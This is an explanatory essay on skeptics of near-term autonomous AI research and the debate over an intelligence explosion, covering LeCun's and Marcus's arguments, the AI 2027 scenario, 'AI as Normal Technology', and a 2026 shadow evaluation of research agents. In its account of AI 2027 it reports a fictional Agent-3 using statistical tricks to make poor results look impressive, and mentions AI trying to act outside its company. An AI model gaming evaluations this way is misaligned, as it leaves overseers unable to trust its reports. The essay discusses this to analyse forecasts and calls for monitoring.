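# Skeptics of Near-Term Autonomous AI Research: Narayanan and Kapoor, LeCun, and Marcus

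## Before 2025: why LeCun and Marcus thought language models could not do research

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Because AI companies now use LLMs to write code and run experiments, some forecasters expect autonomous AI research within a few years. This means AI systems would carry out AI research without human direction, from choosing hypotheses to judging results. Recursive self-improvement might follow, with AI building better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. If this loop keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

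Four prominent researchers doubt some part of this. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, developed the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and spent 12 years at Meta before leaving to found AMI, a company with a rival approach (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spent many years at New York University, has criticized neural networks since the 1990s. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, studies the gap between what AI products are supposed to do and what they do. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* with Narayanan, studies how researchers measure AI systems and where the measurements mislead.

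Their doubts cover four claims, which people often run together:

1. Language models cannot do original research. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a July talk at MIT, wrote that LLMs "do not really reason" and do not really plan. In Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), a March interview, LeCun applied the point to scientific discovery. Marcus held something narrower. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that neural networks need other components beside them, and named automated scientific discovery as a field where AI could one day contribute most.
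2. AI systems will not automate AI research soon. LeCun's 2023 slides put human-level AI "years to decades" away, an estimate for general ability and not for AI research in particular. They also say that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. Marcus wrote in 2018 that the automation of machine-learning development still had "a long way to go", and gave no date.
3. Automating AI research would not set off an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor took up this forecast in April 2025, in the essay "AI as Normal Technology". LeCun came near the subject in 2023 with the remark that cat-level and dog-level AI will arrive before the human-level kind, which suggests gradual progress but is no argument about self-improvement. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, set the matter aside and aimed at reliable intelligence, "not necessarily superhuman or self-improving".
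4. Even rapid progress in the laboratory would change society slowly. This is the central claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay.

Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others. If an AI system discovered a better training method, that would refute the claim about original research, but hospitals might still take a decade to change how they work. Before 2025, LeCun and Marcus mainly questioned what the models themselves could do, and they gave different reasons.

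### LeCun on data, world models and planning

LeCun proposed an alternative to language models in the 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which Dawid and LeCun (2023) summarized in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. The alternative centers on an internal world model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. At Brown University (2026), LeCun said that if a system can predict what the world will be like after an action, "you can use that for planning."

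In the planning process on LeCun's MIT slides, a perception module estimates the present state of the world, and an "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts where that sequence would lead. A cost module measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and the actor revises the sequence until the cost is as low as possible. The system then carries out the first action. LeCun's example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top-level plan contains "get to the airport", which becomes the goal of a lower-level plan (go down to the street, hail a taxi), and so on. Choosing an experiment has much the same structure, since the researcher has to imagine what each candidate would reveal before spending money on one.

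On LeCun's account, an LLM has no such stage. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. In his March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun likened this to a distracted person answering an easy question without thinking. Fridman objected that predicting one token at a time could still produce something profound if the LLM had a good enough world model. LeCun replied that this assumes the LLM has one. His objection therefore depended less on how LLMs produce words than on whether learning to predict text can produce a world model, to which he answered "most probably no".

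LeCun based his argument on how much data language models and children take in. An LLM of that time learned from about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child's visual cortex has received about 10^15 bytes, roughly 50 times as much data as the LLM.

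The comparison is striking but loose. Fridman pointed out that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more information than a byte of vision. The write-up *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* notes that the optic nerve's true data rate may be ten times lower, which would cut the factor of 50 to about 5. Marcus, who agrees with LeCun that AI needs internal models, had already noted in a 2020 footnote that blind children develop rich internal models without any visual input.

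LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in "some reality", but allowed that this reality could be simulated. Much of AI research happens inside computers, where a model can change a program, run it and see the result. The data argument is therefore stronger against household robots than against automated AI research.

### The error argument

LeCun's best-known argument is a line of algebra. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and nothing ever brings it back. Then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

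P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, that gives about 37% at 100 steps and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun accepted that training could make e smaller, but called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

The algebra needs two assumptions. One is that errors are independent, so that a slip at step 10 makes a slip at step 11 neither likelier nor rarer. LeCun stated it openly: a slide from a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, includes the words "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption when talking to Fridman. The other is that errors are permanent. Suppose instead that the system notices and repairs 99 of every 100 errors. The rate of lasting errors falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the picture changes:

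| Steps | No repair | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 37% |

The last row supports LeCun's argument on one point. Repairing errors delays the decay but doesn't eliminate it, so a long enough task still fails at any fixed rate of lasting error. But that makes the argument a question of measurement. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and says we need to test whether errors remain unrecoverable once a verifier, a program that checks the output, guides the model.

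Researchers have since tested both assumptions. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context; the rest follow from grammar and what the text has already established. If only those 9% can go badly wrong, a 1,000-token answer has 90 risky tokens, and at a 1% error rate per token it has about a 40% chance of avoiding a serious error, instead of 0.004%. They also suggest that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text does. Reliability would then fall much more slowly than exponentially as answers get longer, but this remains a hypothesis. They concede that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

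In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, only steady execution. Models that answered directly did worse than LeCun's formula predicts. The best of one group, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was nearly perfect on the first turn but fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Increasing model size did not eliminate this effect.

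In reasoning training, which spread from late 2024, developers reward a model for reaching correct answers, and it learns to write out long intermediate work before it answers. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes no longer made such models less accurate on later steps. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, could not complete four steps in a single turn. R1, the reasoning model made from it, completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) likewise treats written reasoning as an error-correcting mechanism. Written reasoning also weakens another objection on LeCun's slides, that an LLM uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, because a model can use far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one by writing thousands more tokens before it answers.

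The same formula can also support optimism, because small gains in accuracy greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. As Sinha and colleagues show, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row, and at 99.9%, about 690.

The most extreme demonstration of repair comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of a fairly small LLM, and repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on one alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

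p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves. A lead of four leaves about one in a hundred million, which gives a 99% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake. Their system finished it with no errors.

So the claim that LLMs must break down on long tasks was disproved in 2025. But the puzzle had an easy way to tell right from wrong, which research often lacks. Meyerson and colleagues assumed the division into steps, and their voting method works only where the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. Arbuzov and colleagues observe that voting does not help when a model lacks some piece of knowledge, because every sample fails in the same way. Some AI research tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can score the result against a fixed measure, such as training speed or whether a proof is valid. In open-ended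 research, the researcher must also choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would count and recognize a dead end.

### Marcus on generalization

Marcus's objection is about how neural networks learn, and it predates LLMs. In 1997 he trained small networks to return whatever number they were given, f(x) = x, a rule a person sees after three or four examples. The numbers were in binary, and all the training examples were even. The networks got those examples and some new even numbers right, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, a network returned 14, because even numbers in binary always end in 0 and it had never been trained to output a 1 in the last position.

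In the 2018 paper, Marcus argued that the much larger networks of the day still had this weakness. They could interpolate among examples like those in their training data but did poorly beyond them. Among other evidence, he cited a test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang of sixteen systems that answered questions about a short passage. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

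The remedy Marcus proposed in 2020 was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the kind of operation that ordinary software performs on variables. A program that computes y = x + 2 does so for every number, including numbers it has never been given. One of his models for such a hybrid was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combines neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves and plays less well without the search. Hybrid design was the first of four steps he proposed. The others were large-scale knowledge, reasoning, and "cognitive models" that keep track of people and things as they change.

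He illustrated the need by asking GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, where someone's clothes were if they had left them at a dry cleaner the day before and not yet picked them up. GPT-2 answered, "At my mom's house". In 2020, GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes." In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that a newer version of GPT-3 had correctly answered that they were at the dry cleaner's. Alexander gave that version 4.5 out of 6 on a set of prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. By 2023, GPT-4 answered all the prompts in Alexander's post correctly, although they had been online long enough that they could have been in its training data.

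In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that the model now handled several of the old prompts correctly, though it still produced excuses for a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court. He also offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, because he expected them to succeed. They disagreed less than their tone suggested. Alexander argued that each particular failure tends to disappear within a year or two, and he said outright that this did not prove Marcus wrong about the deeper deficit. But a deficit that shows up in different questions each year is a poor basis for a forecast, because a model can fail a puzzle about furniture and doorways and still find a faster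 way to train neural networks.

### Models with code and proof checkers

The other major change after 2024 was tool use. LeCun's 2023 slides list using calculators, search engines and databases among the things LLMs are not good at, along with reasoning, planning and mathematics. Two or three years later, models routinely wrote programs, ran them and used the error messages to correct them. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown pointed to mathematical Olympiad problems that models had solved even though the problems were not in their training data. Models also improved at writing computer-checked proofs. In the programming language Lean, a small, trusted program verifies every step of a proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an engineer's surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex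 proof steps by itself in tools of this kind.

Marcus counts all this as his victory. In his April 2026 essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he examined leaked source code of Claude Code and found a 3,167-line component full of hand-written if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He called the program "neurosymbolic", the usual term for the hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods that he favors. He also applied the term to AlphaProof, which pairs a neural network with Lean, and to Code Interpreter, which lets ChatGPT run programs. He had made the same argument about two reasoning models in his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*.

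Marcus has a good point about the engineering. Companies that had invested in ever larger networks did surround them with exact, rule-following software, and the combination is more reliable at some tasks than the network alone. But the LLM has the larger role in these systems. It comes up with the proof that Lean accepts or rejects, and it writes the code that an interpreter runs. In 2020 Marcus argued that more data and a better architecture would not be enough for systems like GPT-2 and that "a more fundamental rethink is required", yet successors to those systems now do the inventive half of the work. His category of hybrid systems is also very broad. In 2020 it included Google Search, and if it includes any model that calls a program, his prediction that good AI would be hybrid could hardly have failed. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus himself calls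 the neurosymbolic approach "not a panacea" and only a starting point.

Whether a system is labeled a hybrid or a pure network makes no difference to the forecast of autonomous AI research, because either would start the same loop if it improved AI. The claim that language models cannot produce anything original had become hard to defend by March 2026, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison 2026). The AI-written proofs of late 2026 went much further. But Knuth had chosen the problem, and the engineer at Galois still had to act as Claude's "project manager".

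## 2025: "AI as Normal Technology" answers the forecast of an intelligence explosion

In April 2025, the widely read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecast that AI would be choosing its own research problems and managing the work before the end of 2027. The forecast is written as a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research until its human staff can barely follow the work. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher.

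### From coding agents to superintelligence

In the story, OpenBrain first concentrates on AI that can program, partly because software can check code automatically and partly because the company's own code makes good training material. An AI that codes well lets researchers run more experiments, which lead to better training methods. The AI built with those methods then speeds up the next round of experiments.

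Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the gain with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. They count only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, and exclude progress from buying more chips. The dates below are from their first published forecasts, which they have since revised.

| Date in the scenario | AI system | Progress multiplier |
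|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable coder that needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" | 4 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 copies, now doing most of the research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 |

Eli Lifland, another co-author, told the Lawfare podcast that a superhuman coder is as good as the best human coder but much faster and cheaper. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times as fast. Extra coding helps less and less once other parts of the work become bottlenecks. Since about half of past progress came from more computing power, this fourfold speedup only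 about doubles the overall rate of progress.

OpenBrain still lacks "research taste", the ability to decide what to study next and which experiments to run. Agent-2 has about as much of it as a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that taste is hard to train, because feedback comes slowly and there is little data. But in their forecast, an AI that codes this well can quickly build training exercises for its own weak skills. A thousand copies share a few hundred chips and a set of research challenges, and they score higher for more impressive progress.

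By September, Agent-3's research has produced Agent-4. Some 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed, and OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every week. Only a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents faster progress. Agent-5 follows in November and is twice as far above the best human genius in AI research as that genius is above a typical OpenBrain scientist.

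Most of the acceleration therefore happens in the six months when the multiplier goes from 4 to 50, and it depends on AI learning research taste. That step is shaky because an AI scored on how impressive its results look may learn to make poor results look impressive. In the scenario, Agent-3 does this for a while, using the same statistical tricks as human scientists. *AI 2027* calls the multiplier of 4 an "uncertain best guess". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that a detailed story is always less likely to come true than a vague one.

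### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* twelve days after the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the timing was a coincidence, so the essay is not a reply to the scenario in particular. But they reject "fast takeoff" in general, meaning a short, steep climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor.

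They divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns these into products, and diffusion spreads the products through firms, institutions and habits. In slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion in two and gave each stage an example and a speed limit:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
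| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Unreliable results, and the last stretch of work that makes a capability useful |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Reorganizing firms, changing laws and norms |

The evidence for slow diffusion comes mostly from outside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

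Scott Alexander and his co-authors on the scenario replied that summer in the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered with an American Medical Association survey. It found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. The survey is more informative than the 76% figure because it separates risky uses from routine ones.

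But an intelligence explosion depends on AI companies using their own models, not on doctors using them. Alexander and his co-authors point out that these companies face little regulation, know the tools well and start using the latest models quickly. Slow adoption by hospitals would delay an AI company's research only if the company needed to learn something from those hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "decades" for this part of their view. In the essay they apply it to AI's "transformative economic and societal impacts", and in his slides Narayanan describes the transformative effects as unfolding "over decades". In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on 1 May 2025 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (since renamed AI as Normal Technology), they apply it to diffusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. They argue that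 its arrival would bring no sudden change, because industries would still need many other innovations before they could use it. In the scenario, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, and by then companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers.

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't put a date on the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project inferred from the essay's analogy between AI and the Industrial Revolution that they expected the next great change to be 50 to 100 years away, but said this was a guess. A year later, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens wrote that the essay has significant flaws and is popular mainly because people, the blogger included, would like it to be true. When a reader on the discussion site LessWrong objected that this response seemed to repeat Alexander's, oliviahelens agreed that the two overlap a great deal. The essay's appeal is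 not evidence about whether a slowly changing economy would also slow research inside the AI companies.

### Exams, cars and learning by doing

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow diffusion also slows research. The software engineer Steve Newman describes their argument as a feedback loop in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft. Inventors learn what to fix from the people who use their products, so each round of invention has to wait until people have used the results of the last one.

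Narayanan and Kapoor argue that test scores can't replace that experience. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor see a general pattern in which the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. If the same holds in AI research, high scores on verifiable tasks are weak evidence that a model can do open-ended research.

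Their main example of learning from use is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI will often have to learn "within real organizations doing real tasks", which limits how fast it can improve. Cotra asked whether it might instead learn where data is easy to get and then transfer the skill.

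Alexander and his co-authors object that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. They argue that the long feedback loops reflect how much data present AI needs, and that future AI need not require as much. The point about future AI is reasonable, but the teenager is a poor example because a sixteen-year-old has already spent sixteen years seeing and moving, the kind of experience that LeCun counts as training data.

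AI research looks more like chess than driving in one respect, because most experiments run on computers and a failed one injures nobody. But chess is also a task whose results can be checked, whereas the scenario requires AI to become good at open-ended research.

### Crowded fields and self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that progress in AI methods has kept up with the number of AI papers, which has been doubling in less than two years. They argue that researchers crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, has dominated for most of a decade despite its known weaknesses. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more.

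In their July 2025 essay "Could AI slow science?", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in science as a whole, more papers need not mean more progress, which they call the "production-progress paradox." They add in their September guide that competition can lead scientists to spend the time AI saves on an arms race with little benefit to society.

Human researchers crowd around the same ideas partly because they compete for the same grants and citations. AI researchers might do this even more if they are copies of one model with the same habits. Alternatively, a company might assign ten thousand of them to unfashionable ideas at little cost. In 2025 there was hardly any evidence for either outcome. The AI Futures Project agreed that conformity is a risk for AI research, but no more than for everything else.

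Narayanan and Kapoor discuss recursive self-improvement in a short passage. "Perhaps recursive self-improvement in methods is possible," they write, "resulting in unbounded speedups in methods," but they give no date for it. They note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and they consider "a gradual increase in the role of automation in AI development" more likely than "a singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved."

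Alexander and his co-authors reply that their forecast has no discontinuous moment either. An exponential curve is continuous, they argue, but so is the face of Mount Everest, and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it." They are right that a multiplier passing through 4, 25 and 50 within half a year is still rising continuously, and "AI as Normal Technology" gives little reason to expect a slower rise.

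In the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they should have been more explicit about recursive self-improvement. They do not think it would lead to superintelligence, because there are "external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems" that no improvement in the AI's own design can remove. They also thought that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it and had more fundamental problems left to solve than they had realized. Anthropic has since reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that AI is speeding up its AI development but not yet doing all of it. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they could be entirely wrong, and that this would be more likely if recursive self-improvement arrived. They gave less detail about the bottlenecks to building AI than about those to deploying it, although the bottlenecks to building it matter more for an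 intelligence explosion.

### An illustration: how bottlenecks limit the speedup

Both sides appeal to bottlenecks, and a hypothetical example shows why they can still reach such different conclusions. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on coding and analysis and 10 on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding and analysis 100 times faster, they take 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9 days, about a ninth of the original time. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the 10 days of waiting would remain, so the project could never go more than 10 times as fast.

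In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.9 and s = 100, this gives a speedup of about 9. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. It assumes that the tasks are done one after another, that the mix of tasks stays the same, and that the tasks that are not sped up take as long as before.

The formula puts a hard limit on the speedup only while f stays fixed. If AI learns to do most of the remaining work and f rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the same s = 100 gives a speedup of about 50. Kokotajlo and colleagues' multipliers, which rise from 4 to 50 in six months at OpenBrain, can be read in this way. For research to go four times as fast, the work that AI cannot accelerate must take up no more than a quarter of the original time, and for it to go 50 times as fast, no more than 2%.

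Better research taste could shorten the waiting time, which would violate the formula's last assumption. Newman gives an example from the scenario, in which AI researchers watch every training experiment and stop the unpromising ones early, freeing chips for the others. But AI can also create work for people, who in the scenario need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. If OpenBrain required that check, its staff would become the bottleneck, however fast Agent-3 was.

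### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether intelligence is the right thing to measure. They consider power, "the ability to modify one's environment", more important. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, despite having nearly the same genes, because they have better tools and knowledge. By the same reasoning, a very intelligent AI would have only as much power as people and institutions gave it.

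Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks at which AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess. They expect no such gap in forecasting events like elections, where much of the outcome is chance, or in persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project replied with a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same kind of argument to argue that no machine can be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and "larger" is therefore undefined, even though a jumbo jet is larger than a person. AI Futures Project also said that the best forecasters of one generation keep losing to those of the next. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this misreads them, because they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI also makes the humans in the comparison more capable.

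Second Thoughts connects this to AI research. If chance decides much of what happens in the real world, even a very intelligent AI might be only a little better than a good scientist at picking research directions. That would weaken the scenario but not rule it out, because hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4, working fast and without sleep, could still get a great deal done even if each were only a good researcher, as long as they had enough chips for their experiments. The distinction between intelligence and power matters more later, when such an AI tries to act outside the company.

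### What the two camps agreed on

On 12 November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their expectations had not changed much. They describe one side as expecting AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. The other side expects gradual, year-on-year growth, like that from earlier technologies.

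The two sides agreed on more than their public quarrel suggested. Kapoor and his four co-authors accepted that AI may keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, even as its economic impact grows to rival that of the internet. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that AI should therefore not control critical systems alone. They called for independent audits, more openness from developers, and governments that can keep track of the industry. They also agreed that no company should be able to carry out recursive self-improvement without outside monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor could sign that without expecting recursive self-improvement soon, since a company that tried it and failed would still have had reason to keep the attempt quiet.

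## Summer and autumn 2026: two measurements of AI doing AI research

In 2025 the two camps argued about open-ended AI research with hardly any measurements of it. Two appeared in 2026, and they seem to support opposite conclusions. In August, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI agents with six days and thousands of dollars made little progress on two real research questions. In November, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

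### How the shadow evaluations worked

Most earlier tests gave agents a verifiable task, such as making a training program run faster, and so left out open-ended research. A few developers had instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. But when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

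Kirgis and colleagues tried a third method, the shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. They then asked those authors to grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

They did this with two papers. One was about whether developers can break an LLM's personality down into traits and control each one separately by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about an alarm for TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm would go off when the network's accuracy drops on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

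Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to helper agents for days. Each agent had $3,000 of credits for calls to the model, further credits for renting chips, and full access to the web. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. Before the runs, twelve collaborators who study AI agents had estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept". Their estimates varied widely, from 10% or less to 95%, with a median of 30%.

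### One run, from first idea to rejection

The TabPFN agent began well, with hypotheses that resembled the ones the human authors had started with. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, after small experiments on artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh approach, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist.

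The agent's engineering after that was good. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When a test on a second network seemed to overturn its negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. It then put its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and the draft was rated a "weak reject" every time. It stopped work with three and a half hours left. After the extension, it submitted a version that its own AI reviewer still rated a weak reject, and it left 59% of its model credits unspent.

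Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none could work. The agent had also proposed a substitute alarm that used only the network's predictions. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but 0.60 on real data. Still, Nguyen wrote that the signals the agent had given up on don't work, and he praised the agent's honesty about the paper's limitations. So the agent was probably right about the ideas it tested, but wrong to stop looking for others.

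### What went wrong, and what didn't

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs:

1. The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. They relied on small, synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries.
2. They responded to criticism of an experiment's design by adding caveats, seldom by designing a better experiment.
3. They made small corrections but never abandoned a failing approach and started again, although they could have given the problem to a helper agent with no memory of the earlier attempts.
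4. They had little sense of time or money. A person with hours left and a rejected draft would probably have kept working.
5. They lost track of instructions. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and ended it after five. Both papers also ran past the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Some co-authors attribute the second failure to a lack of creativity, others to an inability to abandon a first interpretation.

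The AI reviewers did better than the agents. They found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents, and open-ended research would become more like a verifiable task. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

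The agents also exceeded some expectations. Nine collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but neither did. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except that the researchers had to patch one bug in OpenClaw. Seven collaborators had expected the agents to report results selectively, but the researchers found no sign that they had misrepresented data to make a finding look better. The personality agent also produced a small result that surprised its grader. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave broadly, and the agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not.

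To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, the researchers repeated the TabPFN run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, at the "ultra" setting. This agent did better in that it found a real dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spent most of it moving between hypotheses, and again made no novel contribution.

Two questions and five runs, including two early trials, are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed them toward negative results. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They planned follow-up runs with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

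The core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Their views matter more for the interpretation than for the scores. The core team chose the questions and decided which failures to emphasize, but the graders' objections are specific, and the AI reviewers had raised many of them too. There is fairly strong evidence that these agents could not do this work, but much weaker evidence about open-ended research in general or about later models.

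### What Anthropic reported about its own work

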